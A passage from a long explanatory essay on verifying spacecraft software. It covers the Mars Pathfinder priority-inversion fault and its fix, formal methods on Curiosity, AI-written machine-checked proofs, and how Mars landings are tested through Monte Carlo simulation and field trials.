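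Reeves's team knew about priority inversion and had guarded against it in several other places where tasks shared critical data. VxWorks offered the same protection for the lock behind `select()`, but Wind River had left it off by default to make the function faster. Reeves accepts that the team probably misunderstood how this part of VxWorks worked, and says "We just missed it." A model checker could have found the inversion only if its model included this lock, and an engineer who had overlooked the lock would have had no reason to include it.

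NASA's experts at first ruled out the operating system as the cause of the resets and concentrated on the code JPL had written for the mission, according to *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997). The fault was in a standard operating-system function with a setting that didn't suit the way JPL used it.

### What the tests had missed

The error could appear only when the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Before launch, the team had tested the software up to the best case it expected, with high data rates and a lot of scientific activity. The mission exceeded that case because the lander could send data from the surface faster than planned, so it did more science. The heavier load made the error more likely. Lloyd Keith, JPL's engineer for the flight computer, told McHale that the team had tested all the tasks at high rates, but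 not all at once.

The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. In *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, Jones (1997) reported a talk by David Wilner, Wind River's chief technical officer. According to that report, one or two resets had occurred during months of preflight testing, and the engineers decided that a hardware glitch was probably to blame. Reeves denies that anyone forgot the problem or thought it unimportant. He says the team gave it a lower priority than the landing software and ran out of time.

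Reeves's account is firsthand, but he was defending his own team's decision. Jones heard the story third hand. Both say the team made the decision because a failure in the landing software would have ended the mission, whereas the lander could recover from a reset on the surface. The decision looks sound in hindsight, since the landing succeeded and the team lost only some days of work to the resets.

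### Reproducing the fault on Earth

After the second reset, before they understood the cause, controllers planned to schedule activities one after another instead of at the same time. This made the error less likely because it reduced the work of the medium-priority tasks. They also gave up some science to look for the cause. In JPL's planning log for the rover, Mishkin (1997) recorded that Sojourner would stay in safe mode for all of sol 9 while engineers diagnosed the lander.

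To find the cause, the team repeatedly ran the same activities on a duplicate of the lander's computer system at JPL. The flight software contained a tracing tool that recorded events such as interrupts, messages and calls to `select()`, keeping only the most recent ones. David Cummings at JPL had built the tool to find an error in an early version of VxWorks for the lander's processor, and Lisa Stanley at Wind River had extended it.

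The trace was too large to send from Mars, so the team did not use it in flight. But they had left the trace tool in the software, on the principle that engineers should fly exactly what they have tested. The scheduling task was already programmed to stop the trace and print it whenever it found the distribution task unfinished. The team could therefore look for the fault without changing the software. Any added code might have altered the timing and hidden the error.

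The team reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours. By then it had also traced the fault to the lock and identified the likely fix, according to *Priority Inversion*, Reeves's 1999 article on the repair. The team had failed to reproduce the problem before landing, but now it knew much more about what the computer had been doing when the fault occurred. Reeves agrees with Jones that the team could never have worked out the cause without the tracing tools.

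### How priority inheritance limits the wait

The fix was a rule called priority inheritance. If a task holds a lock that more urgent tasks are waiting for, it temporarily takes on the highest priority among them. In the example, the weather task would inherit the distribution task's priority at 45 milliseconds. The medium-priority tasks could no longer delay it, so it would release the lock half a millisecond later. The distribution task could then finish long before the deadline.

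*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) shows that this rule limits the wait. If *n* less urgent tasks share *m* locks with an urgent one, the urgent task waits for at most min(*m*, *n*) of the stretches of code in which those tasks hold a lock. With five such tasks, three locks and no stretch longer than 1 millisecond, the longest possible wait is 3 milliseconds, however busy the medium-priority tasks are. The paper also analyses a second rule, the priority ceiling protocol, which shortens the worst-case wait further but requires programmers to work out in advance which tasks will use each lock.

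Butler Lampson and David Redell had already described priority inversion and a similar remedy in a paper first presented in 1979, as Schneider (1998) pointed out in a reply to Jones. Their paper did not calculate how long a task might have to wait.

The limit applies only if every task releases its locks within a known time. Priority inheritance also can't prevent a deadlock in which two tasks each hold a lock that the other needs.

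The 1990 paper also contained a mistake, despite its informal proof. Its rule was that a task returns to its original priority when it releases a lock. Suppose the weather task holds two locks, and a different urgent task is waiting for each. If the weather task returns to low priority after releasing the first lock, medium-priority tasks can interrupt it again and keep the second urgent task waiting. The weather task should instead drop to the highest priority among the tasks still waiting for it. Several textbooks repeated the mistake. Computer scientists have since used a theorem prover to check a proof of the corrected rule.

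### Four questions before changing one setting

Wind River's software already supported inheritance, so the repair meant changing one stored value from off to on. Reeves's team still had four concerns. The value applied to every lock that `select()` created from then on, and the team couldn't easily change only the one that had caused trouble. Nobody knew how this would affect the rest of the software. The change might also slow the computer down, since Wind River had left inheritance off for speed. And `select()` itself might behave differently.

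The team asked Wind River to study the last two questions. Its engineers concluded that the loss of speed would be minimal and that `select()` would behave as before, provided no two tasks ever waited for the same source of messages. This was true on Pathfinder, though it might not be on another spacecraft using the same operating system. JPL answered the other two questions through its own analysis and tests, and it tested the whole system extensively before sending anything to Mars.

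### How the correction reached Mars

To repair the software, the team sent the spacecraft the differences between the version on board and the corrected version on Earth. A special program on the lander, with many checks of its own, then applied them to the copy on board. According to Jones, engineers instead uploaded a short C program, and an interpreter that happened to remain in the flight software ran it and changed the setting. Many retellings include this detail, but it is wrong. The interpreter, or shell, did work on the spacecraft, but the team did not use it for the repair.

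Reeves took the blame for the confusion. Wilner had asked him about the repair before giving the talk. Reeves couldn't find his notes, so he answered from memory and got it wrong.

The lander could hold two complete copies of its software, and engineers could replace either from Earth. They always kept one original copy untouched so the computer could start reliably if a patch went wrong, according to *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (1999) in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. Reeves said that engineers always build in a way to change the software, partly because they often can't finish all of it before launch. Pathfinder's team had already used this ability on the way to Mars. A mission status report from the flight described plans to correct errors that testing had found since launch.

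The magazine's introduction to the interview makes another common mistake by dating the start of the resets to 27 September 1997 and connecting them with the loss of contact that ended the mission. The resets began in July. The lander sent its last data on 27 September, after working for nearly three times its 30-day design life, and JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission* (1997) gives battery failure as the likely cause of the lost contact.

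### What the repair depended on

Engineers could repair the lander because it could still receive commands after a reset. Each reset stopped the day's remaining activities, but the data in memory survived as long as the power stayed on. Engineers had also prepared for a broken radio receiver. In that case, the lander would have carried out a 60-day mission by itself, but nobody could have sent it a patch.

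The watchdog helped by turning a hidden delay into an obvious failure. If the fault had only made some measurements slightly wrong, engineers might not have noticed it. The lander recorded which check had failed, and engineers knew what they had told it to do that day. The duplicate on Earth then supplied the detailed data that was too large to transmit. The repair also depended on Wind River, because the relevant setting was undocumented and only someone who had studied the source code was likely to know about it.

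All this took time, but the lander could wait. Losing a full day would have been a real but tolerable loss, about 3% of the planned 30-day mission. The controllers' stopgap also let work continue while engineers tested the fix.

### Why a landing cannot wait for a repair

An incident on 4 July shows how quickly these conditions disappear before a landing. Manning (2013), in *Pathfinder's Mars Landing*, recalls that half an hour before the spacecraft was due to enter the atmosphere, telemetry showed some valves open that should have been closed. The valves were not critical, but the old landing software had behaved this way. During the cruise the team had installed a new version that coped better with noise and radar outages. Both versions were still on board, and the computer might have started the old one.

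A restart command would take 11 minutes to arrive, which left the team barely ten minutes to decide. Restarting the computer so close to the atmosphere was also risky, so they didn't want to do it unless the version was wrong. The telemetry did not include the version number, and there was no time to request it.

Reeves and the mission manager, Richard Cook, then remembered Jordan Kaplan, a colleague who had died in a plane crash that April. The programmers had put his name, in his memory, into the filler text that the new software sent when it had too little data to transmit. An engineer decoded some of the filler and found the name, so the team left the computer alone.

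After that, nobody on Earth could have changed the outcome. A signal and its reply took 22 minutes, far longer than the descent, and the team later needed many hours just to reproduce the resets.

The engineers had instead designed the landing software to continue after several resets on the way through the atmosphere, and had tested this on the ground. A restart can clear a fault that depends on unlucky timing, but not a mistake in the landing instructions, because the computer starts again with the same code.

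## How much of a mission's software has been formally checked?

JPL has described in unusual detail how it looked for software errors on the Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012. Static analysers examined all of Curiosity's code every night, and a model checker examined a few critical parts. Chien's list of the formal methods the project used does not include a full proof of the software.

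### Model checking on Curiosity

Curiosity's software had a few million lines, more than all previous Mars missions combined. It ran 120 tasks in parallel, which created many opportunities for race conditions. These had already caused serious trouble on earlier missions.

JPL used SPIN to look for timing errors in the rover's software. For small algorithms, a tool called Modex extracted a model directly from the C code. For larger subsystems, engineers wrote the model by hand. They checked the algorithm that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at startup, the flash memory file system, and the data management subsystem. Most of these checks found subtle timing errors, which the team corrected before launch. The team also rechecked the file system's model after every change to the code, and this often caught mistakes that programmers had just made.

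Curiosity's data-management subsystem, with about 45,000 lines of C, was the largest part of the software that JPL modelled by hand. That is 1.5% of the rover's code if the total was three million lines. The model had about 1,600 lines, or one for every 28 lines of code, while the 1997 model of the Remote Agent had one for every six. The programming languages differed, but the Curiosity model probably left out considerably more detail.

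NASA's rules prevented JPL from publishing the flight code, so the team demonstrated its method on a published algorithm for a queue that several tasks can use at once. The algorithm's inventors had summarised a proof that it was correct. A master's student later tried to formalise that proof with a theorem prover and found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. That attempt took several months, and proving a corrected version took several more. Leslie Lamport, the creator of TLA+, then showed that a model checker could expose the flaw in less than two days, most of which went into writing the model. Modex and SPIN can find it with a single command in about 12 seconds. The trace shows a task receiving the same value twice.

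The 12-second search covers only one task that adds ten values and another that removes them, while the theorem prover established that the corrected algorithm works in general.

### Forty thousand review comments

JPL ran four static analysers (Coverity, Codesonar, Semmle and Uno) on all of Curiosity's code. It used four because their reports overlapped surprisingly little, which suggests that each missed many problems the others found.

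The tools' reports went into the same review system as comments from human reviewers. The programmer responsible for each module had to agree with each item, disagree, or ask to discuss it. In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, the team handled about 10,000 human comments and 30,000 tool reports. About 84% led to a change in the code, and the rate was nearly the same for people and tools. Programmers disagreed with about 12%, but were overruled in the final review in a third of those cases.

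The total is well over 30,000 changes, though not all corrected real errors, since the tools also enforced JPL's coding rules. People were better than the tools at noticing design flaws, but the number they found fell quickly when a session covered more than a few hundred lines. They could not have read millions of lines with the same care every night.

### From warnings to proof

A static analyser works out what could happen at each line of code. Suppose the code reads one of ten stored temperatures, numbered 0 to 9, and takes the number from a message that can contain anything from 0 to 255. If the code uses the number without checking it, the analyser warns that it may be too large. If the code first rejects anything above 9, the possible range narrows to 0 to 9 and the warning disappears.

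Nobody has to write a specification for this, because reading past the end of a list is wrong in any program. But the analyser would not report an error if the program read the wrong one of the ten temperatures. To detect that mistake, someone has to specify which temperature the program should read.

A model checker can search for violations of such a statement, as SPIN did for the Remote Agent's locks, but only in a finite model. A full proof covers the code itself and every possible input. It usually relies on induction. If a property holds when the program starts, and every step preserves it, then it holds after any number of steps. For example, a queue may keep a count of its items. The count starts at 0 with an empty queue, goes up by one with each addition and down by one with each removal, so it is always right, and nobody needs to search through every possible queue. The hard part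 is finding properties that every step preserves, and a large program needs very many of them.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes its machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification says. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, proving Perseverance's 56,000-line onboard planner would take nearly 130 person-years, and proving three million lines would take about 6,900. The ratio of proof to code varies, though. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, it is only eight to one, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

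### What other autonomous software received

Most of the autonomous software in Chien's survey went through less formal checking than Curiosity's:

| Software | Lines of code | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, on Deep Space 1 | not given | SPIN on part of the executive; automatic checks of plans |
| Autonomous Sciencecraft, on Earth Observing One | over 100,000 | static analysers; automatically generated checks on commands |
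| WATCH, image analysis on the Mars Exploration Rovers | not given | static analysers |
| AEGIS, target selection on three rover missions | just under 30,000 | static analysers |
| IPEX, a small satellite with an onboard planner | not given | static analysers |
| Onboard planner for Perseverance | about 56,000 | static analysers |

Only the Remote Agent went through a model checker. In every case most of the work went into testing and human review.

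These methods leave some defects behind. Besides the shuttle's rate and the broad survey's, Chien gives rates for leading companies and for military systems, which widen the range for a program as long as Perseverance's planner:

| Software surveyed | Remaining defects per thousand lines | Defects in 56,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 0.1 | about 6 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | about 11 |
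| Broad reliability survey | 1.4 | about 78 |
| Military systems | 5 to 55 | 280 to 3,080 |

The figure of six is a rough guide at best. The highest defect rate is 550 times the lowest, and another project's programmers may take less care than the shuttle's did. Defects are also spread unevenly through a program, so an average over all the Remote Agent's lines would have given little warning of the deadlock in its newer code. Surveys count only the defects that somebody found, so a rarely used program may appear better than it is.

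Chien reports that most of the anomalies during Earth Observing One's autonomous operations were systems-engineering problems that showed up in the software, rather than basic coding errors such as misusing memory. Static analysers may have already removed most of the coding errors, or such errors may have been rare to begin with. Either way, most of the problems in flight were of kinds that static analysis, the only formal method most of these missions used, does not detect.

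### Four obstacles to formal methods

Chien gives four reasons why missions have not used formal methods more. One is the work of writing specifications. To prove that a planner produces only valid plans, engineers need formal descriptions of the spacecraft, the planning algorithm and what makes a plan valid. The planner already needs the description of the spacecraft, but the other two are mainly for the proof and take a great deal of effort to write. They may also contain mistakes, in which case the proof establishes the wrong thing.

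A spacecraft's time, resources and geometry are also hard to represent in a form that a checker can handle. A model of only a rover's clock and battery, with time in whole seconds and charge in whole percentages, has about nine million combinations for one sol, before any activities are added. Coarser steps make the model smaller, but the checker can then miss a plan that drains the battery slightly too far. Real missions also involve pointing directions, free space around the rover and several ways of measuring time. However, Chien notes that practical problems are usually bounded, so they rarely need the most general types of logic.

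Even with a good model, a complete search may be impractical. If each of Curiosity's 120 tasks were independent and had only two states, running or waiting, the combined model would have 2¹²⁰ states, or about 10³⁶. Engineers can search part of such a space for violations and split the work between many computers. A partial search often finds errors much faster than testing does, but like testing, it cannot show that no errors remain.

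Finally, few people know how to do this work, because it requires understanding both the spacecraft and the checker well enough to decide what a model can safely leave out. World-class experts did the concurrency analysis for Curiosity, and SPIN's author, Gerard Holzmann, worked at JPL. Most projects can't count on having such expertise in-house.

Chien still thinks formal methods may be the best chance for reliable autonomy, because testing and human review scale worse. A system with ten on-off conditions has 1,024 combinations to test, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Someone has to set up each test and judge whether the result was right. Reviewers have to understand every new interaction.

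A model checker faces the same exponential growth in cases but checks them much faster. SPIN searched the Remote Agent model in seconds, while ten tests on a realistic testbed took weeks. This comparison overstates the model checker's advantage, because each test exercised the whole program, while each state was one small configuration of a simplified model. The argument for formal methods also rests partly on ruling out the alternatives, which is a good reason to want them to work on large autonomous systems but doesn't show that they will.

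### When a language model writes the proof

Writing proofs has since become much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

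The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed large numbers of generated inputs to a library and watch for crashes. Claude turned each test into the claim that, for every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude then wrote a proof about the compiled program, and the proof checker Rocq checked it.

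OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them to know they are valid. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. This is strong evidence that proof can now improve ordinary software, but Claude's work is not directly comparable with the 20 person-years spent on seL4. The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. Claude's proofs also apply to programs that run a single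 task on a modelled RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists multithreading problems and malfunctioning hardware among the risks the proofs don't cover. Curiosity had 120 tasks, and the failures on Deep Space 1 and Pathfinder both came from the timing between tasks.

Recent work on flight software has been more modest. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave two language models the written requirements and C code for nine aerospace control components. The models turned the requirements into assertions, and a conventional verifier, ESBMC, checked the code against them. Collins Aerospace (2026), in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, proposes having language models write system models and data-format specifications, which people can inspect more easily than code. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of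 Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, NASA Johnson Space Center, 2026) describes the need for correct behaviour at every level of the control software for the Gateway lunar station. None of this work amounts to a full AI-written proof of a mission's flight software.

### Which obstacles cheap proof removes

Automating proof writing does the most to relieve the shortage of experts. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal-methods firm Galois, reports that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". A year or so later, a small group produced proofs for 239 test programs in weeks. Experts still have to choose what to prove and which model of the machine to trust, but they no longer have to write every step.

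It also removes much of the tractability problem for programs that run one task at a time, because a proof by induction doesn't have to visit every state. The Anthropic project shows this on real code. Whether the same is true for software with many interacting tasks is still unknown. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Claude recently found race conditions by writing models in Lean and TLA+, but finding some errors is easier than proving that there are no others.

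Representation improves less. Proof assistants can already express continuous quantities, which engineers often avoided because the proofs were so laborious, so easier proofs should help. But some tools will still be unable to express certain requirements, as Wayne (2026) stresses in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. For instance, TLA+ evaluates each possible run of a system separately, so it can't directly express the requirement that a rover should complete its plan on 95% of sols. Nor can any proof establish that a battery model matches the battery on Mars.

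Writing the specification remains the largest obstacle. Tolmach and Klaus, who argue that it is now the bottleneck, work for a company that sells verification and so have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but they support it with independent studies. In one, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. The leading language models in that benchmark wrote nearly all their specifications correctly, but the specifications scored only about 46% for matching the real program.

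A specification can also make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus give the example "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", which is false because the right answer is 45. A language model translated this into Lean but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the checker would rightly accept a proof of the translated statement.

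A similar pattern appeared when a programmer used language models to prove a fix for the software fault behind the 2023 failure of UK air traffic control. In *Using algebra and LLMs to verify a flight-plan bug fix in Lean*, jameshh writes that the models were "excellent at grinding routine proofs" but "not great at specs". The work became manageable only after the programmer restated the problem algebraically.

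Errors can also be in code that the proof didn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, according to a post on kirancodes.me. In 105 million test runs, lean-zip's own code had no memory errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the tests still found two bugs outside the proofs, at least one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. Pathfinder's fault in 1997 was also outside the team's own code, in the operating system beneath it.

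The Anthropic project could cover 123 libraries partly because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows its specification, but zlib already had a published standard. An onboard planner has no such standard. A proof that Perseverance's planner never crashes would be useful and may soon be practical. Proving that its plans always leave enough charge for the night would first require engineers to define "enough" for every season and state of the battery.

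## How is a landing that nobody can steer tested beforehand?

Even a complete proof of a rover's landing software would not cover the wind, the parachute or the ground. Engineers can't rehearse the whole landing on Earth either. Curiosity came down under the largest supersonic parachute ever used at Mars, and a rocket-powered frame then lowered it to the surface on cables. Way explains in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* that a full test of this sequence is impossible because Earth's atmosphere and gravity are different. Perseverance reused the design, and Villar, Giovingo and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* that its team could not completely "test as you fly".

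Engineers therefore simulate the landing thousands of times, and use tests on Earth to check that the simulation is realistic.

### A landing with 682 unknowns

A trajectory simulation starts with the spacecraft's position, speed and orientation shortly before it reaches the atmosphere. It calculates the forces on the spacecraft at that instant, including gravity, drag, lift and thrust, and how they change its motion over the next fraction of a second. It repeats this until touchdown. NASA's Langley Research Center simulated Curiosity's landing with a program called POST2. The simulation tracked 14 separate bodies, including the rover, the parachute, the heat shield and eight weights that the capsule ejected on the way down. It also included the rover's flight software, whose guidance code steered the simulated capsule.

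A single run shows only what would happen if every number in it were right. Nobody knows in advance how dense the air will be on landing day or exactly how much drag the parachute will produce. Engineers therefore give each uncertain quantity a range of values and a probability for each part of the range. For every run, the computer draws one value for each quantity at random. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. Three runs might look like this, with invented numbers and only a few of the inputs:

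| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry angle, compared with the plan | 0.02° steeper | 0.01° shallower | as planned |
| Air density, compared with the forecast | 8% higher | 5% lower | 12% lower |
| Capsule mass, compared with the estimate | 2 kg more | 1 kg less | 3 kg less |
| Parachute drag, compared with tests | 3% lower | 6% higher | 1% lower |
| Error in the capsule's estimate of its position | 0.4 km | 1.9 km | 0.9 km |
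| **Result:** peak deceleration | 13.4 g | 12.3 g | 12.1 g |
| **Result:** distance from the target | 1.1 km | 5.2 km | 2.6 km |

Curiosity's landing simulation had 682 random inputs and recorded 4,834 outputs from each run, which the team condensed into a scorecard of about 700 statistics. Way later compared the real landing with a set of 8,001 simulated landings. For Perseverance, NASA says that engineers modelled landings "thousands of times in all possible landing conditions", though the simulations could cover only the conditions included in the models.

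The simulation also simplified the software's timing. On the real rover, one program stepped through 145 planned events while another switched between 39 guidance modes, and the two ran independently. The simulation ran them one after the other. Way found that this shifted some events by up to 110 milliseconds and considered the difference harmless for predicting the flight. But a simulation that always runs two programs in the same order can't reveal a race condition between them, however many landings it simulates.

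### Checking the simulation before launch

A simulation's results are only as good as its models of the atmosphere, the parachute and everything else. On Perseverance, engineers had to certify every model by comparing it with test data or a separate analysis. NASA's Mars programme also requires more than one complete simulation of each landing, according to Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell (2018), in *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing*. POST2 produced Perseverance's official results, and JPL checked them with its own program, DSENDS. A second program can expose a coding mistake in the first, but probably not a wrong assumption about Mars that both teams share.

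Villar and colleagues also say that checking the written requirements is not enough for a landing. Their team drew up a tree of every condition and event that had to go right, and some of these had no matching requirement. Where the evidence for a branch was incomplete, the team did more work or sent the remaining risk to a formal review.

### The landing ellipse and the margins

The touchdown points from all the runs form an elongated cloud on the map, and engineers draw an ellipse around most of them. If the points follow a two-dimensional bell curve, an ellipse that reaches *k* standard deviations from the centre contains a fraction 1 − e^(−*k*²/2) of them. That is 39% for one standard deviation, 86% for two and 98.9% for three. Mission requirements often specify three. Lafleur concluded in *Trading Robustness Requirements in Mars Entry Trajectory Design* that this choice seems to be a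 rule of thumb borrowed from other fields.

Curiosity's last landing ellipse before entry measured 18.7 by 6.4 kilometres and contained 99% of the simulated landings. The ellipses of earlier landers were around 100 kilometres long. Those landers could not steer in the atmosphere, so a patch of dense air or a slightly steep entry moved the landing point. Curiosity could correct for both by rolling to redirect its lift. Most of the remaining error came from inaccuracy in the capsule's estimate of its own position. The smaller ellipse let the team aim for flat ground beside a mountain that rises about 5.5 kilometres above the crater floor.

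Engineers also compare the other outputs with the limits of the hardware. The gap between a limit and the worst values in the simulation is the margin. For several quantities, the rover's sensors later supplied the real value:

| Quantity | Limit | Actual landing | Distance from the middle of the predictions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 12.5 km | 2.4 km | 0.75 |
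| Peak deceleration during entry | 15 g | 12.6 g | −0.47 |
| Peak rotation rate | 120°/s | 69°/s | 0.96 |
| Peak angular acceleration | 37.1 rad/s² | 10.9 rad/s² | 0.22 |

These are good predictions, especially for the rotation, which comes from a capsule swinging under a parachute and is hard to model. Way's comparison used a navigation estimate completed three days after the landing, but this only changed the length of the ellipse from 18.71 to 18.59 kilometres.

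### What thousands of clean runs prove

If each simulated landing fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the largest failure probability still reasonably compatible with *n* straight successes. For large *n*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

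After 8,001 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.037%, or about one in 2,700 landings. Engineers who only needed to show a failure rate below 1% could stop after 299 such runs. Computing time is cheap, so they could in principle lower the bound as far as they liked.

But the bound applies only to landings on the simulated Mars. The Remote Agent also ran thousands of times on the ground without a failure before it deadlocked in space.

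Something similar happened to Curiosity, but it did no damage. One of its guidance modes began at the top of the atmosphere and ended when the deceleration reached 0.2 g. This took at least 46 seconds in every simulated run, but 45.875 seconds in flight. If the models had been right, the flight time would have been equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking with the simulated times, so the chance of it falling outside their range would have been 2 in 8,002. Way compared fewer than 30 such intervals, so if the models were right, even one result like this should occur in fewer than one landing in 100.

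A better explanation is that the model of the upper atmosphere was wrong. Way estimates that the air density multiplied by the capsule's drag coefficient must have been about 20% higher than expected. The guidance software corrected for the difference, and very little of the braking happens at that height. Some landers have crashed because of conditions their simulations left out.

### One failure in a billion hours

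Ricky Butler and George Finelli, researchers at Langley, argued in 1993 that no practical amount of testing could show that software was safe enough for the most critical uses. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concerns systems such as an airliner's flight controls, where the tolerable rate may be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that software meets this rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 computers in parallel would still take 34 years, and after any fix to the software, the earlier hours might no longer count.

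Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One is to track how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate from the trend, but they found that this still takes far too much testing at such low failure rates. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 independently written versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that failures are independent enough would also require an impractical amount of testing.

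Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 with a different argument. They argued that if a system has run for some time without failure, and there is no other evidence about it, there is only an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. Stronger evidence from other sources would improve the odds, but they doubted that anyone had enough to show a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

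Littlewood and John Rushby offered a partial answer in 2012. They considered a complicated system with a backup so simple that it might contain no faults at all. Suppose testing shows that the main system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and experts who have proved the backup correct put the chance of any remaining fault at 1%. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that both fail on a given use is then at most 1 in 100,000, far lower than testing alone could show. The weak point is the 1%, which is a judgement about whether the proof and its specification are right, and no test can measure it.

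The objection has less force for a Mars landing, which lasts seven minutes and happens once. Nobody needs to show a failure rate of one in a billion, and a few thousand runs are enough to bound it well below 1%. Making the runs match conditions on Mars is harder, and adding more runs doesn't help with that.

### Finding a safe spot in Jezero Crater

Perseverance had to land in Jezero Crater, which NASA had once considered too dangerous. The area contained cliffs, rocks and dunes that could trap a rover. No target ellipse several kilometres across could avoid all of these hazards, so the spacecraft had to choose a safe spot within the ellipse during the descent. It did this by comparing the view below with a map, a method JPL calls terrain-relative navigation.

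*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) describes how the spacecraft found its position. The system could start at heights up to 4,200 metres, while the capsule hung from its parachute and its computer's estimate of its position might be off by 3.2 kilometres. A camera took about one picture a second. The computer used the capsule's height and tilt to redraw parts of each picture as they would look from directly above, at the scale of the map.

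The computer then searched the map in two stages. According to JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation*, the coarse stage used five patches from each of three pictures. The computer compared each patch with every position in an area of the map about 12 kilometres across, at 12 metres per pixel, and chose the best match. It discarded any match that was inconsistent with the others. Once it had a rough position for the spacecraft, it began the fine stage, using a map with twice the detail and a much smaller search area. It matched up to 150 small patches per picture and combined the matches with readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The design called for a position error of no more than 40 metres, which the system was expected to achieve within ten seconds in 99% of cases.

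A second program then chose where to land, using a map of hazards that the team had prepared from orbital pictures. If the expected landing point was too dangerous, the spacecraft would fly to the safest point it could reach, according to JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars*. Fuel was one of the limits on how far it could fly (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*).

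Johnson lists the conditions in which the vision system was meant to operate. The capsule had to be tilted by less than 45 degrees and descending at between 60 and 115 metres per second. The ground had to slope by less than 15 degrees, and the sun had to be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon. If the vision system failed to find its position, the older landing system could still bring the rover down. The team said this design "does no harm", although the rover would then have needed luck to miss the hazards.

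### Two thousand tests from five helicopter runs

Spirit and Opportunity, the two Mars Exploration Rovers that landed in 2004, had a simpler system of this kind. Late in development, engineers realised that steady wind could push the landers sideways fast enough to tear their airbags. They added a camera that took three pictures during the descent, and software that calculated the sideways speed from how features moved between them. Thrusters could then cancel that speed.

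*Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, lists requirements that allowed the software to give a wrong answer in fewer than 0.1% of cases and no answer in up to 10%. A wrong answer could wreck a landing that would otherwise have succeeded, while no answer left the lander no worse off than without the camera. The software therefore made four separate estimates, compared them with the motion sensors' readings, and withheld its answer if they didn't agree.

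*Field Testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers Descent Image Motion Estimation System* (Johnson, Willson and colleagues, 2005) explains why simulation was not enough. Simulations could run thousands of cases with pictures taken from Mars orbit, but those pictures did not come from the landing camera or show how the appearance of hills and shadows changes as a camera gets closer. In October 2002 the team mounted a copy of the camera on a helicopter and flew it over three test sites in the Mojave Desert. The sites were a dark lava field, which was rough and had little contrast, sand dunes, whose repeating patterns software can easily confuse, and a dry lake bed, which was almost featureless.

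The tests differed from a landing in some ways. The landers would descend at about 75 metres per second, which is unsafe for a helicopter near the ground, so the helicopter climbed slowly. The team had no suitable radar altimeter, so it calculated the height from satellite positioning. It ran the flight software afterwards on the recorded data.

Noise in the pictures spoiled four of the nine runs. The other five supplied 1,913 test cases, each made of three pictures. Some cases combined pictures from passes in opposite directions, and some of these exceeded the permitted error of 5 metres per second. Johnson and colleagues traced the problem to slow drift in the test equipment's record of the camera's direction. They excluded all the opposite-direction cases because the landing pictures would be taken only seconds apart. Every remaining case met the requirement.

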